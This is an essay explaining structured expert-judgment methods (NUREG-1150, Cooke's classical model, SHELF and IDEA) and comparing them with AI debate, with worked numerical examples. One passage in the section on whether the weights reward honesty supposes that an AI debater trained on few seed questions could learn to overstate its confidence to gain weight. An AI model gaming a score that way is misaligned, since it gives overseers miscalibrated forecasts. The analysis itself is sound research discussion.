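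Without scores, a badly overconfident expert counts as much as a well-calibrated one, and the training quiz had shown that most of the experts leaned towards overconfidence. An average also treats experts as independent sources even when they share evidence, as A and B did with the pump-seal simulation. The average depends on who is chosen for the panel, too. A lone dissenter on a panel of three gets a third of the weight, even if hardly anyone else in the field would agree.

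The panel's next issue, whether a thin tube in a steam generator would burst before the larger pipes did, shows how much that can matter. If the tube burst first, it would open a path for radioactive material to escape. One expert's median was 3 percent, another's central figure was 0.004 percent, and the third gave 0.01 percent. The plain average is about 1 percent, which comes almost entirely from the first expert's estimate and is a hundred times the third's.

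Performance weights might have helped there, but they would not have solved the problem. The first expert had allowed for tubes that were already defective, which he thought doubled their share of the remaining risk. The third had assumed that no tube was leaking or cracked beforehand, and said that if one was, it would very probably fail. So part of the gap arose because the experts were answering different questions, even after the presentation and discussion. The staff could have dealt with that by asking separately how common such defects were.

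### What came after

From 1990 to 1999 the European Commission and the NRC ran a joint study of the computer codes that estimate the consequences of a nuclear accident, including how radioactive material spreads through the air and enters food. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) describes its methods. The study kept much of the NUREG-1150 routine, including written reasons for every assessment, but added seed questions and used Cooke's classical model to score and weight the experts.

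In the joint study, experts also estimated measurable quantities instead of the codes' own parameters, so they did not have to trust the codes. For plume spread, they might estimate the concentration of a gas at a given distance downwind. Seed questions about such quantities are much easier to find, because researchers can release a harmless gas and measure where it goes.

The NRC later adapted the NUREG-1150 process to estimate how often pipes and other parts of a reactor's cooling system break. According to an NRC description of that work, experts again split a complex issue into simpler parts. A 2011 NRC paper on expert judgment describes a dispute between studies of earthquake hazard at reactor sites. A committee that investigated the dispute concluded that the studies disagreed because of their procedures, not the science. If that is right, how an analyst questions experts can matter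 as much as which experts are chosen.

The most recent guidance is *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (NUREG-2255; Xing and Morrow, 2024). It is meant for technical issues for which data are sparse or do not apply, or that are too uncertain or complex to model accurately.

### What an AI debate has and what it lacks

An AI debate already includes the sixth step, and improves on it in one respect by giving debaters the job of attacking each other's evidence, whereas the in-vessel experts only had to hear one another's. A debater facing the third steam-generator expert would have had an incentive to ask why he had left out cracked tubes.

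Debate lacks most of the steps that came before and after that discussion. The debaters Irving and colleagues described get no training in probability and are rewarded only for winning, so an overconfident number goes uncorrected unless the judge notices it. They also state their answers in front of each other. The debater who favours the 30 km/h limit may say 80 percent because its opponent has said 30 percent, and the judge never learns what it would have said alone.

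Debaters also fail to break the question into parts, or do so too late. A reactor expert worked out how hot the pipe would get before he had a number to defend, whereas a debater starts with a side and looks for parts that support it. Suppose the pro-limit debater had first given a 30 percent chance that the limit does nothing, 50 percent that it cuts the risk of death by a fifth, and 20 percent that it cuts it by a third. If 20 deaths are expected in two years without the limit, the chances of 16 or fewer deaths in those three cases are about 22, 57 and 80 percent, for a weighted average of 51 percent. If the debater then announced 80 percent, it would be claiming much more than its own analysis supports.

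A debate transcript records only what each side chose to tell the judge. Expert A's written account included the weak points of his own simulation, which a debater has no reason to volunteer. A debate also ends with a winner, whereas the hot leg panel ended with three separate estimates of 77, 65 and 87 percent, so people using the study could see how far apart the experts still were.

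## Cooke's classical model: calibration, information and weights

The NUREG-1150 staff gave every expert an equal share in the combined answer. In Cooke's classical model, experts earn their shares by answering seed questions. The name comes from classical statistical testing. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, regard each expert as a statistical hypothesis, namely that the truth will fall where the expert's probabilities put it, and they measure how well the data support it. The whole method fits in five steps:

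1. Each expert gives a 5, 50 and 95 percent quantile for every seed question and every target question.
2. The analyst counts where the true answers to the seed questions fell among each expert's quantiles, and turns the counts into a calibration score.
3. The analyst compares each expert's distributions with a flat one, which gives an information score.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores. An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets zero instead.
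5. Each expert's product, divided by the panel's total, is his or her performance weight. The answer to a target question is the average of the experts' distributions with those weights.

In an invented example, an analyst asks three traffic engineers, Adams, Baker and Clark, about 20 cities that recently lowered their speed limits and have not yet published their casualty counts. For each city, the engineers estimate the percentage change in road casualties over the first year under the new limit. Their answers for one city are as follows.

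| | 5 percent | 50 percent | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | −40 | −15 | +10 |
| Baker | −28 | −14 | 0 |
| Clark | −70 | −20 | +30 |

A debater could answer in the same form. The format assumes a quantity that can take any value in a range, so it suits small counts badly. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of ten healthy coral reefs and an expert whose best guess is that one will fall ill. The only lower number she can offer as a 5 percent quantile is zero, which implies a one-in-twenty chance of fewer than zero sick reefs. Road deaths in a small town are also small counts, so casualties make better questions. Cooke also proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but analysts have rarely used it.

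### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins: up to the 5 percent quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95 percent quantile, and above that. If the expert's probabilities are sound, the true answers should fall in these bins with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Over 20 seeds, the expected counts are one, nine, nine and one.

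Let *s*₁ to *s*₄ be the shares of true answers that actually fell in each bin, and *N* the number of seeds. The analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

where an empty bin contributes nothing. The sum in brackets is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, of the observed shares from the expected ones. It is zero when they match exactly and grows as they move apart. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, *T* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score *C* is the chance that a variable with that distribution is at least as large as *T*. In other words, it is the p-value of the hypothesis that the expert is well calibrated.

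Suppose Adams's counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1, which match the expected counts, so *T* is zero and her score is 1. Baker's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so the truth fell outside his ranges eight times, when the expected number was two. His shares are 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. The two outer bins contribute 2 × 0.20 × ln 4, or 0.555, and the two inner bins contribute 2 × 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.45), or −0.243. The sum is 0.311, and multiplying by 40 gives a *T* of 12.4. The chance of a value that large is about 0.006.

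Clark's ranges are so wide that they never miss. Her counts are 0, 10, 10 and 0, which give a *T* of 4.2 and a score of 0.24. She loses points because 90 percent ranges should miss about one time in ten.

The score falls slowly at first and then very quickly. For an expert with 20 seeds whose misses fall evenly on both sides:

| True answers outside the 90 percent range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
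| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.0001 |

The score also penalizes errors that don't change the number of misses. An engineer with counts of 1, 15, 3 and 1 has the right number of misses, but she scores only 0.03 because 16 of the 20 true answers were at or below her medians. She consistently expects the limits to achieve less than they do.

With fewer seeds the score is coarser. An expert needs at least twenty to score 1, because with fewer the expected counts are not all whole numbers. With ten, the best possible counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which score 0.83. Hanea and Nane compare an expert who achieves this with another whose answers were identical except for four medians, which exactly equalled the true values. That ought to count in the second expert's favour, but a true value that equals the median belongs to the bin below it. Two of the four true values therefore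 moved down a bin, the counts became 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score dropped to 0.39.

Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that the gap between their scores should not be given much importance. The chi-squared approximation is also rough with so few seeds. In their simulations it was visibly off with ten and good with 100. Their advice is sensible for interpreting the scores, but the weights use the scores' actual values, so, other things being equal, the expert with 0.83 gets more than twice the weight of the one with 0.39.

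The formula also requires independent seeds. If a fuel price rise kept cars off the road in all 20 cities, every engineer's errors would tend to be in the same direction. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that seeds with a common cause like this make calibrated experts look less calibrated than they are.

Because *T* grows with *N*, scores from panels with different numbers of seeds are not directly comparable. To compare Baker with an expert who answered ten seeds, the analyst keeps Baker's observed shares but replaces 20 with 10 in the formula. Baker's *T* is then 6.2 and his score 0.10.

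### The information score

The information score measures how much an expert's distribution differs from one that spreads probability evenly over a range. If experts were weighted by calibration alone, Clark would get about a fifth of the weight, even though her ranges are too wide to be very useful.

For each question, the analyst first finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if it is known, then usually extends it by 10 percent of its width at each end. For the city in the first table, the interval runs from −70 to +30, and both limits come from Clark's quantiles. The extended range runs from −80 to +40 and is 120 points wide.

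Within each of an expert's four bins, the analyst spreads the probability evenly, because any other shape would add information that the expert did not give. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of the range that the four bins cover, the score for the question is

*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

Adams's bins are 40, 25, 25 and 30 points wide, or 0.33, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.25 of the range. Her information score is 0.52, Baker's is 1.01 and Clark's is 0.02. An expert whose quantiles matched those of the flat distribution would score zero. Each expert's overall information score is the average over all the seed questions.

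The score has no units, so the analyst can average scores from questions answered in different units, such as minutes of bus delay and percent. When the answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude, analysts usually make the background flat on a logarithmic scale instead of a linear one.

An expert can give a wide range and still get a high information score. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane find that 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 score about the same as 40, 50 and 60. The first 90 percent range is three times as wide, but the expert has put 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17.

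An expert's information score also depends on who else is on the panel. Without Clark, the range for this city would run only from −45 to +15. Adams's score would drop from 0.52 to 0.02, because her answers would fill most of that range, and Baker's would drop to 0.42. Analysts therefore can't compare information scores across studies.

### From scores to weights

An expert's unnormalized weight is

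*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* is at least α, and 0 otherwise

where α is the cut-off. Suppose that the engineers' average information over the 20 seeds is the same as for the one city, and that for now the cut-off is low enough to let everyone through.

| | Bin counts | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.518 | 98 percent |
| Baker | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.01 | 0.006 | 1 percent |
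| Clark | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 1 percent |

Baker is twice as informative as Adams but gets only about 1 percent of the weight, as Cooke intended. An expert can raise the information score just by moving the quantiles closer together, because the score does not depend on what happens. If information counted for as much as calibration, experts could gain weight by being overconfident. Cooke and Goossens therefore chose a measure of information that they call "slow", meaning that large changes in the answers move it only a little. Halving the width of every range adds only about 0.6 to it. To make up for his calibration score, Baker would have to narrow his ranges by a factor of about 10⁴¹, and his calibration would get much worse long before that.

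Colson and Cooke report the same imbalance in real panels, where experts' information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three, while their calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Information therefore matters mainly when experts are about equally well calibrated, or when one of them is as vague as Clark.

The rule works badly when the whole panel is poorly calibrated. If one expert scores 0.0001 and the others score a thousandth of that, the formula gives nearly all the weight to the first, who is still a very poor assessor. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are much better in such cases.

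The combined distribution is a linear pool. For any value *x*, the pool's probability that the answer is at most *x* is

*F*(*x*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*x*) + *w*₃*F*₃(*x*)

where the weights now add up to 1. For the city in the example, the pool's 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles are −42, −15 and +11, almost the same as Adams's own. With equal weights they would be −63, −15 and +24. The median would hardly change, but the 90 percent range would be about two-thirds wider, mostly because of Clark. Averaging the engineers' quantiles instead of their probabilities would give a different result, with a 5 percent quantile of −46 rather than −63.

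Analysts call the combined distribution a "decision maker", although it is only a calculation. It has quantiles for every seed question, so analysts can score it the same way they score a person.

### Choosing the cut-off

Cooke's theory required a positive cut-off but did not determine how high it should be. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) recalls that for a while the developers did not know what to do with the cut-off, until the statistician Simon French suggested choosing the value that gives the pool the best score.

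The analyst needs to test only a few cut-off values, because the pool changes only when the cut-off passes an expert's calibration score. With the three engineers there are three cases: everyone counts, only Adams and Clark count, or only Adams does. The analyst builds the pool for each case, scores it on the seeds, multiplies its calibration by its information and keeps the pool with the highest product. Adams would get all the weight, because her calibration is already perfect and adding the others would only make the pool's ranges wider than hers.

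Cooke and Goossens report a real panel in which the cut-off mattered. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts answered 16 seed questions about office rents in large Dutch cities.

| | Calibration | Information | Weight without a cut-off | Weight with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager 1 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 66 percent | 100 percent |
| Portfolio manager 2 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 33 percent | 0 |
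| Portfolio manager 3 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.7 percent | 0 |
| Risk analyst 1 | 0.00006 | 1.54 | 0.02 percent | 0 |
| Risk analyst 2 | 0.004 | 0.61 | 0.6 percent | 0 |

The weights without a cut-off can be calculated from the published scores. The most informative person on the panel was also the worst calibrated. Portfolio manager 2 would have had a third of the weight without a cut-off and would have passed an ordinary 5 percent test, but the best cut-off removes him. So an expert can get a weight of zero without having done badly.

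In this panel, a pool of managers 1 and 3 would have scored better still. The rule does not allow that pool, because experts must enter in order of calibration and manager 2 was better calibrated than manager 3. On real data, Cooke and Goossens tried dropping the rule and choosing whatever weights maximized the pool's score, but those weights often had little to do with how well each expert had done. They also feared that experts would adjust their answers to influence the result.

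Some analysts avoid excluding any experts. The volcanologist Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these panels, prefers a cut-off so low that everyone keeps some weight. Cooke says this doesn't really fit the theory but has worked well in practice.

Experts with zero weight still affect the result, because their quantiles help set the range for each question. Hanea and Nane re-examine a study of ice sheets and sea level in which only two experts had nonzero weight. Removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

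The pool chosen by the best cut-off can also score worse than a single expert. In a defence study, three experts tied for the highest calibration score possible with 13 seeds, 0.93. A cut-off based on calibration can't separate them, so all three entered the pool, and it scored worse than any of them alone. One of the three gave medians that tended to move with another's, and without that expert the pool did as well as the best experts. Hanea and Nane suspect that correlation between the experts made the pool score worse, but they do not know which kind of correlation has this effect.

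### Weights that vary by question

The weights so far are global, meaning that an expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights instead vary by question. They keep the calibration score from the seeds but replace the average information score with the expert's information score on each question, including target questions.

Suppose two engineers both have a calibration score of 0.6 and an average information score of 0.6. With global weights, each gets half the weight on every question. On a question about bus delays, the one who specializes in buses gives a narrow range with an information score of 0.9, and the other gives a wide range that scores 0.3. With item weights, the bus specialist gets 75 percent of the weight on that question, and the other engineer can get more on a question about pedestrians.

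Item weights work only if experts widen their ranges when they know less, and many people are poor judges of their own ignorance. Cooke and Goossens report anecdotal evidence that item weights do better as experts get more training in probability. They say that analysts in practice use global weights unless item weights are markedly better. Hanea and Nane compared the two on past studies, using the same seed questions that had produced the weights. The item-weight pool was more informative than the global-weight pool in 57 percent of cases but better calibrated in only 21 percent.

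### Do the weights reward honest reports?

Experts who know how the analyst will score them may wonder whether an answer they don't believe would earn them more weight. Cooke requires a method to be neutral, meaning it should encourage experts to state their true opinions.

A score is usually judged to reward honesty if it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Such rules normally score one forecast at a time. Cooke's weight scores a whole set of answers together, so he needed a different definition of when a score rewards honesty.

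An expert's beliefs about the individual seed questions imply an average probability for each bin, which is the share of true answers the expert should expect to fall there. Cooke proved that the product of calibration, information and the cut-off term is asymptotically strictly proper for these average probabilities. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) lists the conditions this requires: the expert regards the quantities as independent, the cut-off is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and the number of seeds goes to infinity.

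This is because an honest and well-calibrated expert's calibration score stays spread out between 0 and 1 however many seeds there are. If the expert misstates the probabilities, *T* grows in proportion to the number of seeds, and in the long run the score falls too close to zero for any plausible gain in information to make up for it.

Critics have focused on how the model performs with few seeds and on single questions. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the scheme gives experts a positive incentive to report honestly "for each variable". Calleo cites Clemen and Flandoli et al. (2011) for the point that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

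With ten seed questions, an expert can raise her expected score by overstating her confidence. Suppose an engineer's beliefs follow normal distributions, and on each question the panel's range is eight of her standard deviations wide. If she reports honest 90 percent ranges, her expected calibration score is about 0.44 and her information score is 0.53, for an expected product of 0.23. If she instead reports her 80 percent ranges as 90 percent ranges, her expected calibration score falls to 0.36, but her information score rises to 0.74, and the expected product is 0.26. That is about an eighth higher, and a calibration cut-off of 0.05 would hardly change the gain. With 100 seed questions, the same bluff would typically bring her calibration score down to about 0.01 and would no longer raise the product.

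Cooke's theorem holds, but it describes panels with many more seed questions than real ones, which most often have ten. It also assumes a fixed cut-off, whereas in practice the analyst chooses the best value after seeing everyone's answers.

More seeds would not fix the other problem, which is that an expert can look honest on average without being honest on every question. Suppose an engineer is certain that casualties in each of 20 cities will change by less than 90 percent in either direction. For nine cities he gives quantiles of −90, +90 and +91, so the truth must fall in the second bin. For another nine he gives −91, −90 and +90, so it must fall in the third. For one of the last two he gives numbers that are all far too high, and for the other, all far too low. His counts must then be 1, 9, 9 and 1, and he gets a perfect calibration score of 1 without knowing anything about speed limits.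 He also looks informative, because each of his first nine answers puts 45 percent of the probability between +90 and +91. If nobody else on the panel went beyond his limits, such an answer would have an information score of about 1.7, compared with about 1.0 for Adams's honest answer.

This is consistent with Cooke. The true answers fall in the bins in exactly the proportions the engineer stated, so he was honest by the theorem's definition, even though he was not honest on any single question.

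Cooke argues in defence that scoring each question separately creates a worse problem. Nane and Cooke imagine somebody who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads. Under the standard rules, the forecaster gets the same total whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100, although 100 heads would make anyone doubt the forecast. In another example, two people each forecast the chance of rain on 1,000 days, using the probabilities 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 percent for 100 days each. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as stated. For the second, it rains on 1 percent of the days with forecasts below 50 percent and on 99 percent of the days with forecasts above it. The second forecaster is badly miscalibrated but gets a better Brier score, about 0.09 against 0.17 for the first (lower is better).

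Nane and Cooke take this to show that rewarding honesty is different from rewarding quality. I find the example less damaging to single-question scores than they do. Anyone who had seen the second forecaster's record would gladly use those forecasts, since they separate wet days from dry ones almost perfectly and only their probabilities need correcting. But the linear pool uses each expert's probabilities uncorrected, so for Cooke's purpose calibration has to come first.

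With human experts the loopholes may matter little. An analyst who interviews an engineer and asks for reasons would notice quantiles of −90, +90 and +91. The milder bluff is harder to spot, but most experts would have to do some mathematics to work it out, and they have professional reputations to protect. A debater trained to maximize its weight has no reputation to protect and doesn't need to do the mathematics. If each training round scored it on ten seeds, it could learn by trial and error to call its 80 percent ranges 90 percent ranges, even if no one intended it to.

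## SHELF: a judged consensus in place of weights

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is a package of templates, slides and software that the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. Ideally, four to eight experts meet for a day. They write down their judgments in private, discuss them, and then agree on one probability distribution. Unlike the classical model, SHELF does not score the experts or weight them by a formula.

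O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a session he ran in July 2014 for the UK Department of Health. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, forecast how many long-term illnesses, such as diabetes, people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. In a second, invented case, a traffic engineer, a police officer, an epidemiologist and a statistician forecast the percentage change in the number of people killed or injured on the city's roads from the 24 months before the speed limit takes effect to the 24 months after.

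### Evidence, definition and training

The organisers first compile an evidence dossier and send the experts a draft so they can add what is missing. For the speed limit, it would contain the Edinburgh and Belfast studies and the city's own casualty records. The experts review the dossier at the start of the meeting and refer to it throughout. This is meant to counter the availability heuristic, people's tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind easily. The engineer will remember the scheme she designed herself but may forget one in another country that had no effect.

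The experts must also all agree on an exact definition of the quantity. In 2014 they forecast only the percentage change in the rate of illness per thousand people, because O'Hagan could get the existing rate from good data and the size of the future population from official projections. A strict definition might also have helped the NUREG-1150 experts who disagreed about steam-generator tubes.

Training comes next, with a practice question. When Dstl tried the method in 2011, four analysts estimated the road distance between Wembley Stadium and Old Trafford. They easily agreed on an answer but at first had trouble understanding quartiles. In O'Hagan's session, preparation took the whole morning, and work on the forecast began at 14:15.

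### Three ways to record a private judgment

Each expert starts by writing down a lowest and a highest plausible value. The engineer writes −50 and +20 percent. The session's facilitator asks her to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside that range. She should widen the range until she would assume such a report was wrong. People who start from a best guess tend not to move far enough away from it, so starting with the extremes helps reduce overconfidence.

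In the quartile method, the engineer then names her median, −15, and splits each half into two equally likely parts, at −24 and −7. She considers the change equally likely to fall in any of the four intervals. To check this, the facilitator can ask whether she would be as happy to bet £10 on a value below −24 as on one between −24 and −15.

The tertile method also uses a median but divides the range into three equally likely parts instead of four. With the same beliefs, she would put the divisions at about −21 and −10.

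In the roulette method, the facilitator cuts her range into bins, usually about ten, and she distributes counters among them. With seven bins and 20 counters, her answer might look like this:

| Change in casualties (percent) | Counters |
|---|---|
| −50 to −40 | 0 |
| −40 to −30 | 2 |
| −30 to −20 | 5 |
| −20 to −10 | 6 |
| −10 to 0 | 5 |
| 0 to +10 | 2 |
| +10 to +20 | 0 |

Seven of the 20 counters are below −20, so she gives a 35 percent chance that casualties will fall by at least a fifth.

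Experts find roulette easy, but O'Hagan recommends the other two methods because people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they see. He asked participants on a training course how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single category for "less than 60" gave it 7.7 percent on average. Those who saw the same category split in two gave the two parts 10.4 percent in total. The group was small, but the result agrees with older experiments. The engineer might put a counter in an end bin just because the bin is there, and each counter adds 5 percent to the bin's probability.

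At this stage the facilitator never suggests a number. O'Hagan asked people on ten courses about the number of Muslims in England and Wales in the 2011 census. About 90 first gave the probability that it exceeded 8 million and then the probability that it exceeded 2 million, while a similar number answered in the opposite order. On average, those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities on both questions, and the pattern held in every course, with one exception. A judge who hears a debater say 80 percent before forming a view is exposed to the same kind of anchor.

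O'Hagan also objects to the 5 and 95 percent quantiles that Cooke's experts give. He asked course participants for an upper limit on how long a drive to Heathrow airport would take. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a limit they were 95 percent confident of or one they were "almost sure" of. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people hear both phrases as "very likely". In Cooke's model, an expert who interprets 95 percent this way will have too few or too many misses on the seed questions, which will lower the expert's calibration score. SHELF has no such check, so it needs questions that people can answer well without one.

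### From four curves to one

Software fits a standard curve to each expert's numbers. The normal distribution fitted to the engineer's quartiles has a mean of about −15 and a standard deviation of about 13, so her 5 and 95 percent quantiles are about −36 and +5. The facilitator reads these two quantiles back to her, and if they look wrong she can revise her answers. Then everyone sees all the curves.

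| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance of a fall of at least 20 percent | Chance of a fall under 5 percent, or a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic engineer | −24 | −15 | −7 | 35 percent | 21 percent |
| Police officer | −8 | −4 | 0 | under 1 percent | 57 percent |
| Epidemiologist | −30 | −22 | −14 | 57 percent | 8 percent |
| Statistician | −18 | −10 | −3 | 19 percent | 32 percent |
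| Plain average | | | | 28 percent | 29 percent |

The experts explain their numbers with evidence from the dossier. The police officer says that drivers ignore signs and cites Belfast. The epidemiologist replies that Belfast changed only its city-centre roads. The facilitator brings in the quieter members, stops people from repeating themselves, and keeps in mind that an argument is no stronger because two people make it. The written record reports what people said without naming them.

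Discussion narrows disagreements without ending them, and O'Hagan doesn't want experts to pretend otherwise. The facilitator therefore asks what a rational impartial observer (RIO) might reasonably believe after seeing all the individual judgments and hearing the discussion. RIO would not agree completely with any expert, but would see some merit in every opinion and find some arguments stronger than others. The police officer can still expect a fall of 4 percent and accept that an impartial listener would expect a larger one. O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, experts have always agreed on RIO's distribution.

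For this stage the facilitator often switches to naming three values and asking for RIO's probabilities. If he asked for RIO's median, the experts would probably bargain over a number between their own medians. Suppose they agree that RIO would give a 30 percent chance of a change below −20, 60 percent below −12 and 80 percent below −5. A normal curve with a mean of −14 and a standard deviation of 11 gives 29, 57 and 79 percent. It can't match all three exactly because it has only two numbers to adjust. If the experts dislike its shape, they can try another curve or change a judgment. In 2014 the experts rejected a symmetric curve and chose a skewed one.

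The panel now gives a 20 percent chance that casualties will fall by less than 5 percent or will rise, compared with 29 percent in the plain average. The police officer's view has lost influence because the panel found his use of Belfast unconvincing. In the classical model, only his answers to seed questions could have reduced his influence.

### Why not use a formula?

A group that uses a formula must first choose one. O'Hagan cites a 1985 paper by Simon French, which names two reasonable requirements for such a formula and reports that no fixed formula can meet both. O'Hagan also asks whose probability distribution a weighted average is. An average of four people's beliefs may be one that nobody holds. In SHELF, the final distribution belongs, at least notionally, to RIO.

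That argument wouldn't matter to a council that only wants good forecasts. If a distribution that no expert holds predicted casualties better, the council should use it. The practical case for discussion is stronger. In a discussion, the police officer can learn from the other experts that he has misread a study, which he couldn't learn from an average. Experts who talk to one another may also notice when they are relying on the same source.

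### Objections and replies

Discussion can also let confident people prevail. Junior experts may defer to senior ones, and two like-minded people can together dominate a group. Burgman and colleagues found that a specialist's standing among colleagues was a poor guide to accuracy, so such deference can make the group's judgment less accurate. The desire to agree may also make a group overconfident.

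SHELF's first defence against groupthink is a private round, in which everyone records an opinion before the discussion. Organisers should also avoid inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another participant. At the end, the facilitator compares the group's uncertainty with the spread of the individual answers. If the group is much surer than that spread suggests and no argument explains why, the facilitator should suspect groupthink.

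The facilitator's skill therefore matters a great deal, and O'Hagan considers it as important as the experts' knowledge. The SHELF website is less strict, suggesting that an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully should be able to do a competent job. O'Hagan's own session supports his stricter view. His panel gave a 20 percent chance to a rise of more than 4 percent in the rate of illness, although all but one of the experts had individually given it at least 25 percent. When he questioned them, they gave reasons, but the record doesn't mention the exchange. He admits that a reader would rightly wonder whether the result was defensible.

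The hardest objection for SHELF is that it doesn't test its experts against known answers. O'Hagan replies that nobody has properly tested any of the leading methods. A fair trial would randomly assign many real experts to different methods and ask them about quantities in their own field whose true values later became known. Studies of Cooke's classical model come closest, but they compare predictions of seed questions, while users care about the targets. This is a fair criticism of the evidence for Cooke's model, but it doesn't justify collecting no evidence, since a SHELF panel can answer seed questions too.

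### SHELF and the classical model on the same questions

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) compared the two methods in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. They were helping to plan a clinical trial of a new test for motor neurone disease and needed probabilities for how well it would perform. Three consultants in neurology and neurophysiology answered ten seed questions about how common the disease is and how doctors diagnose it, first alone and then as a group using SHELF.

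For each seed question, the researchers calculated the classical model's weights from the other nine, so that no question helped set the weights used to predict its answer. They then scored every distribution against the true answer using the squared error of its median, the logarithmic score and the quadratic score. The last two also depend on how much probability the distribution puts near the truth.

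| | Squared error of median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Expert 3 | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Expert 2 | 26.9 | 45.9 | 0.19 |
| Expert 1 | 2939.8 | 48.5 | 0.18 |

Williams and colleagues call the first column a Brier score, although it differs from the Brier score for yes-or-no claims. The classical model had the most accurate medians, and SHELF did best on the other two measures. Both beat every individual expert on all three.

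The group discussion also produced answers that averaging could not. For several of the new test's success rates, the equal-weights curve had separate peaks, while the SHELF curve had only one. One equal-weights curve put high probability on rates near 80 and 100 percent but little on 90 percent, which makes no medical sense. For two other quantities, the group looked at published data on the current test and settled on lower values than its members had given individually.

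However, SHELF had several advantages. The experts saw each seed question a second time, with a facilitator to explain it, and they said the explanations helped. On two questions they improved their answers because they thought more carefully about the time period in the wording. A second private attempt, without discussion, might have produced some of the same gain. The SHELF distributions were also narrower than the others, which could indicate overconfidence.

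The classical model was also at a disadvantage because the experts gave quartiles instead of the usual 5 and 95 percent quantiles. The formulas in the 2020 version of the paper also differ from Cooke's. The information score compares expected with observed shares of true answers, instead of the expert's distribution with a flat one. If the researchers calculated the weights that way, they tested a variant of Cooke's model.

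The weights depended heavily on four of the ten seeds, which asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Expert 1's answers to those four were far from the others'. With all ten seeds, Expert 1 got no weight, and Experts 2 and 3 got 52 and 48 percent. Without the four, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight, 45 percent, against 26 and 29 percent for Experts 2 and 3. Ten seeds and three experts are too few to show which method is better in general.

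The experts also had a conflict of interest. All three had helped to develop or study the new test, and two had worked directly on the trial's grant application. The seeds had to be about existing ways of diagnosing the disease, because those were the only ones with independent data. An expert could answer the seeds accurately and still be too hopeful about the new test.

### Discussion without consensus: IDEA and the York guide

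The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) keeps the discussion but drops the agreed distribution. As Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers, discuss the evidence and the question's wording with a facilitator, and give a second private answer. A formula combines the second answers.

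For a quantity, IDEA's experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value and a best guess, and say how sure they are that the truth lies between the two limits. For an event, they give a lowest, a highest and a best probability. The police officer might give a 20 percent fall in casualties a lowest probability of 2 percent, a highest of 25 percent and a best guess of 10 percent. His second answer is also private, so he can change his mind without conceding in front of the others, or keep his view without holding up the meeting.

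Hemming and colleagues would also hold back background information until the experts have given their first answers, in case they anchor on it. SHELF's experts read the dossier first, so that they don't overlook evidence. Which danger is worse probably depends on how well the experts already know the literature.

IDEA can include seed questions and give better-scoring experts more weight, so it combines discussion with scoring. Its developers tested it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. They report that past performance on similar questions helped identify the most valuable forecasters.

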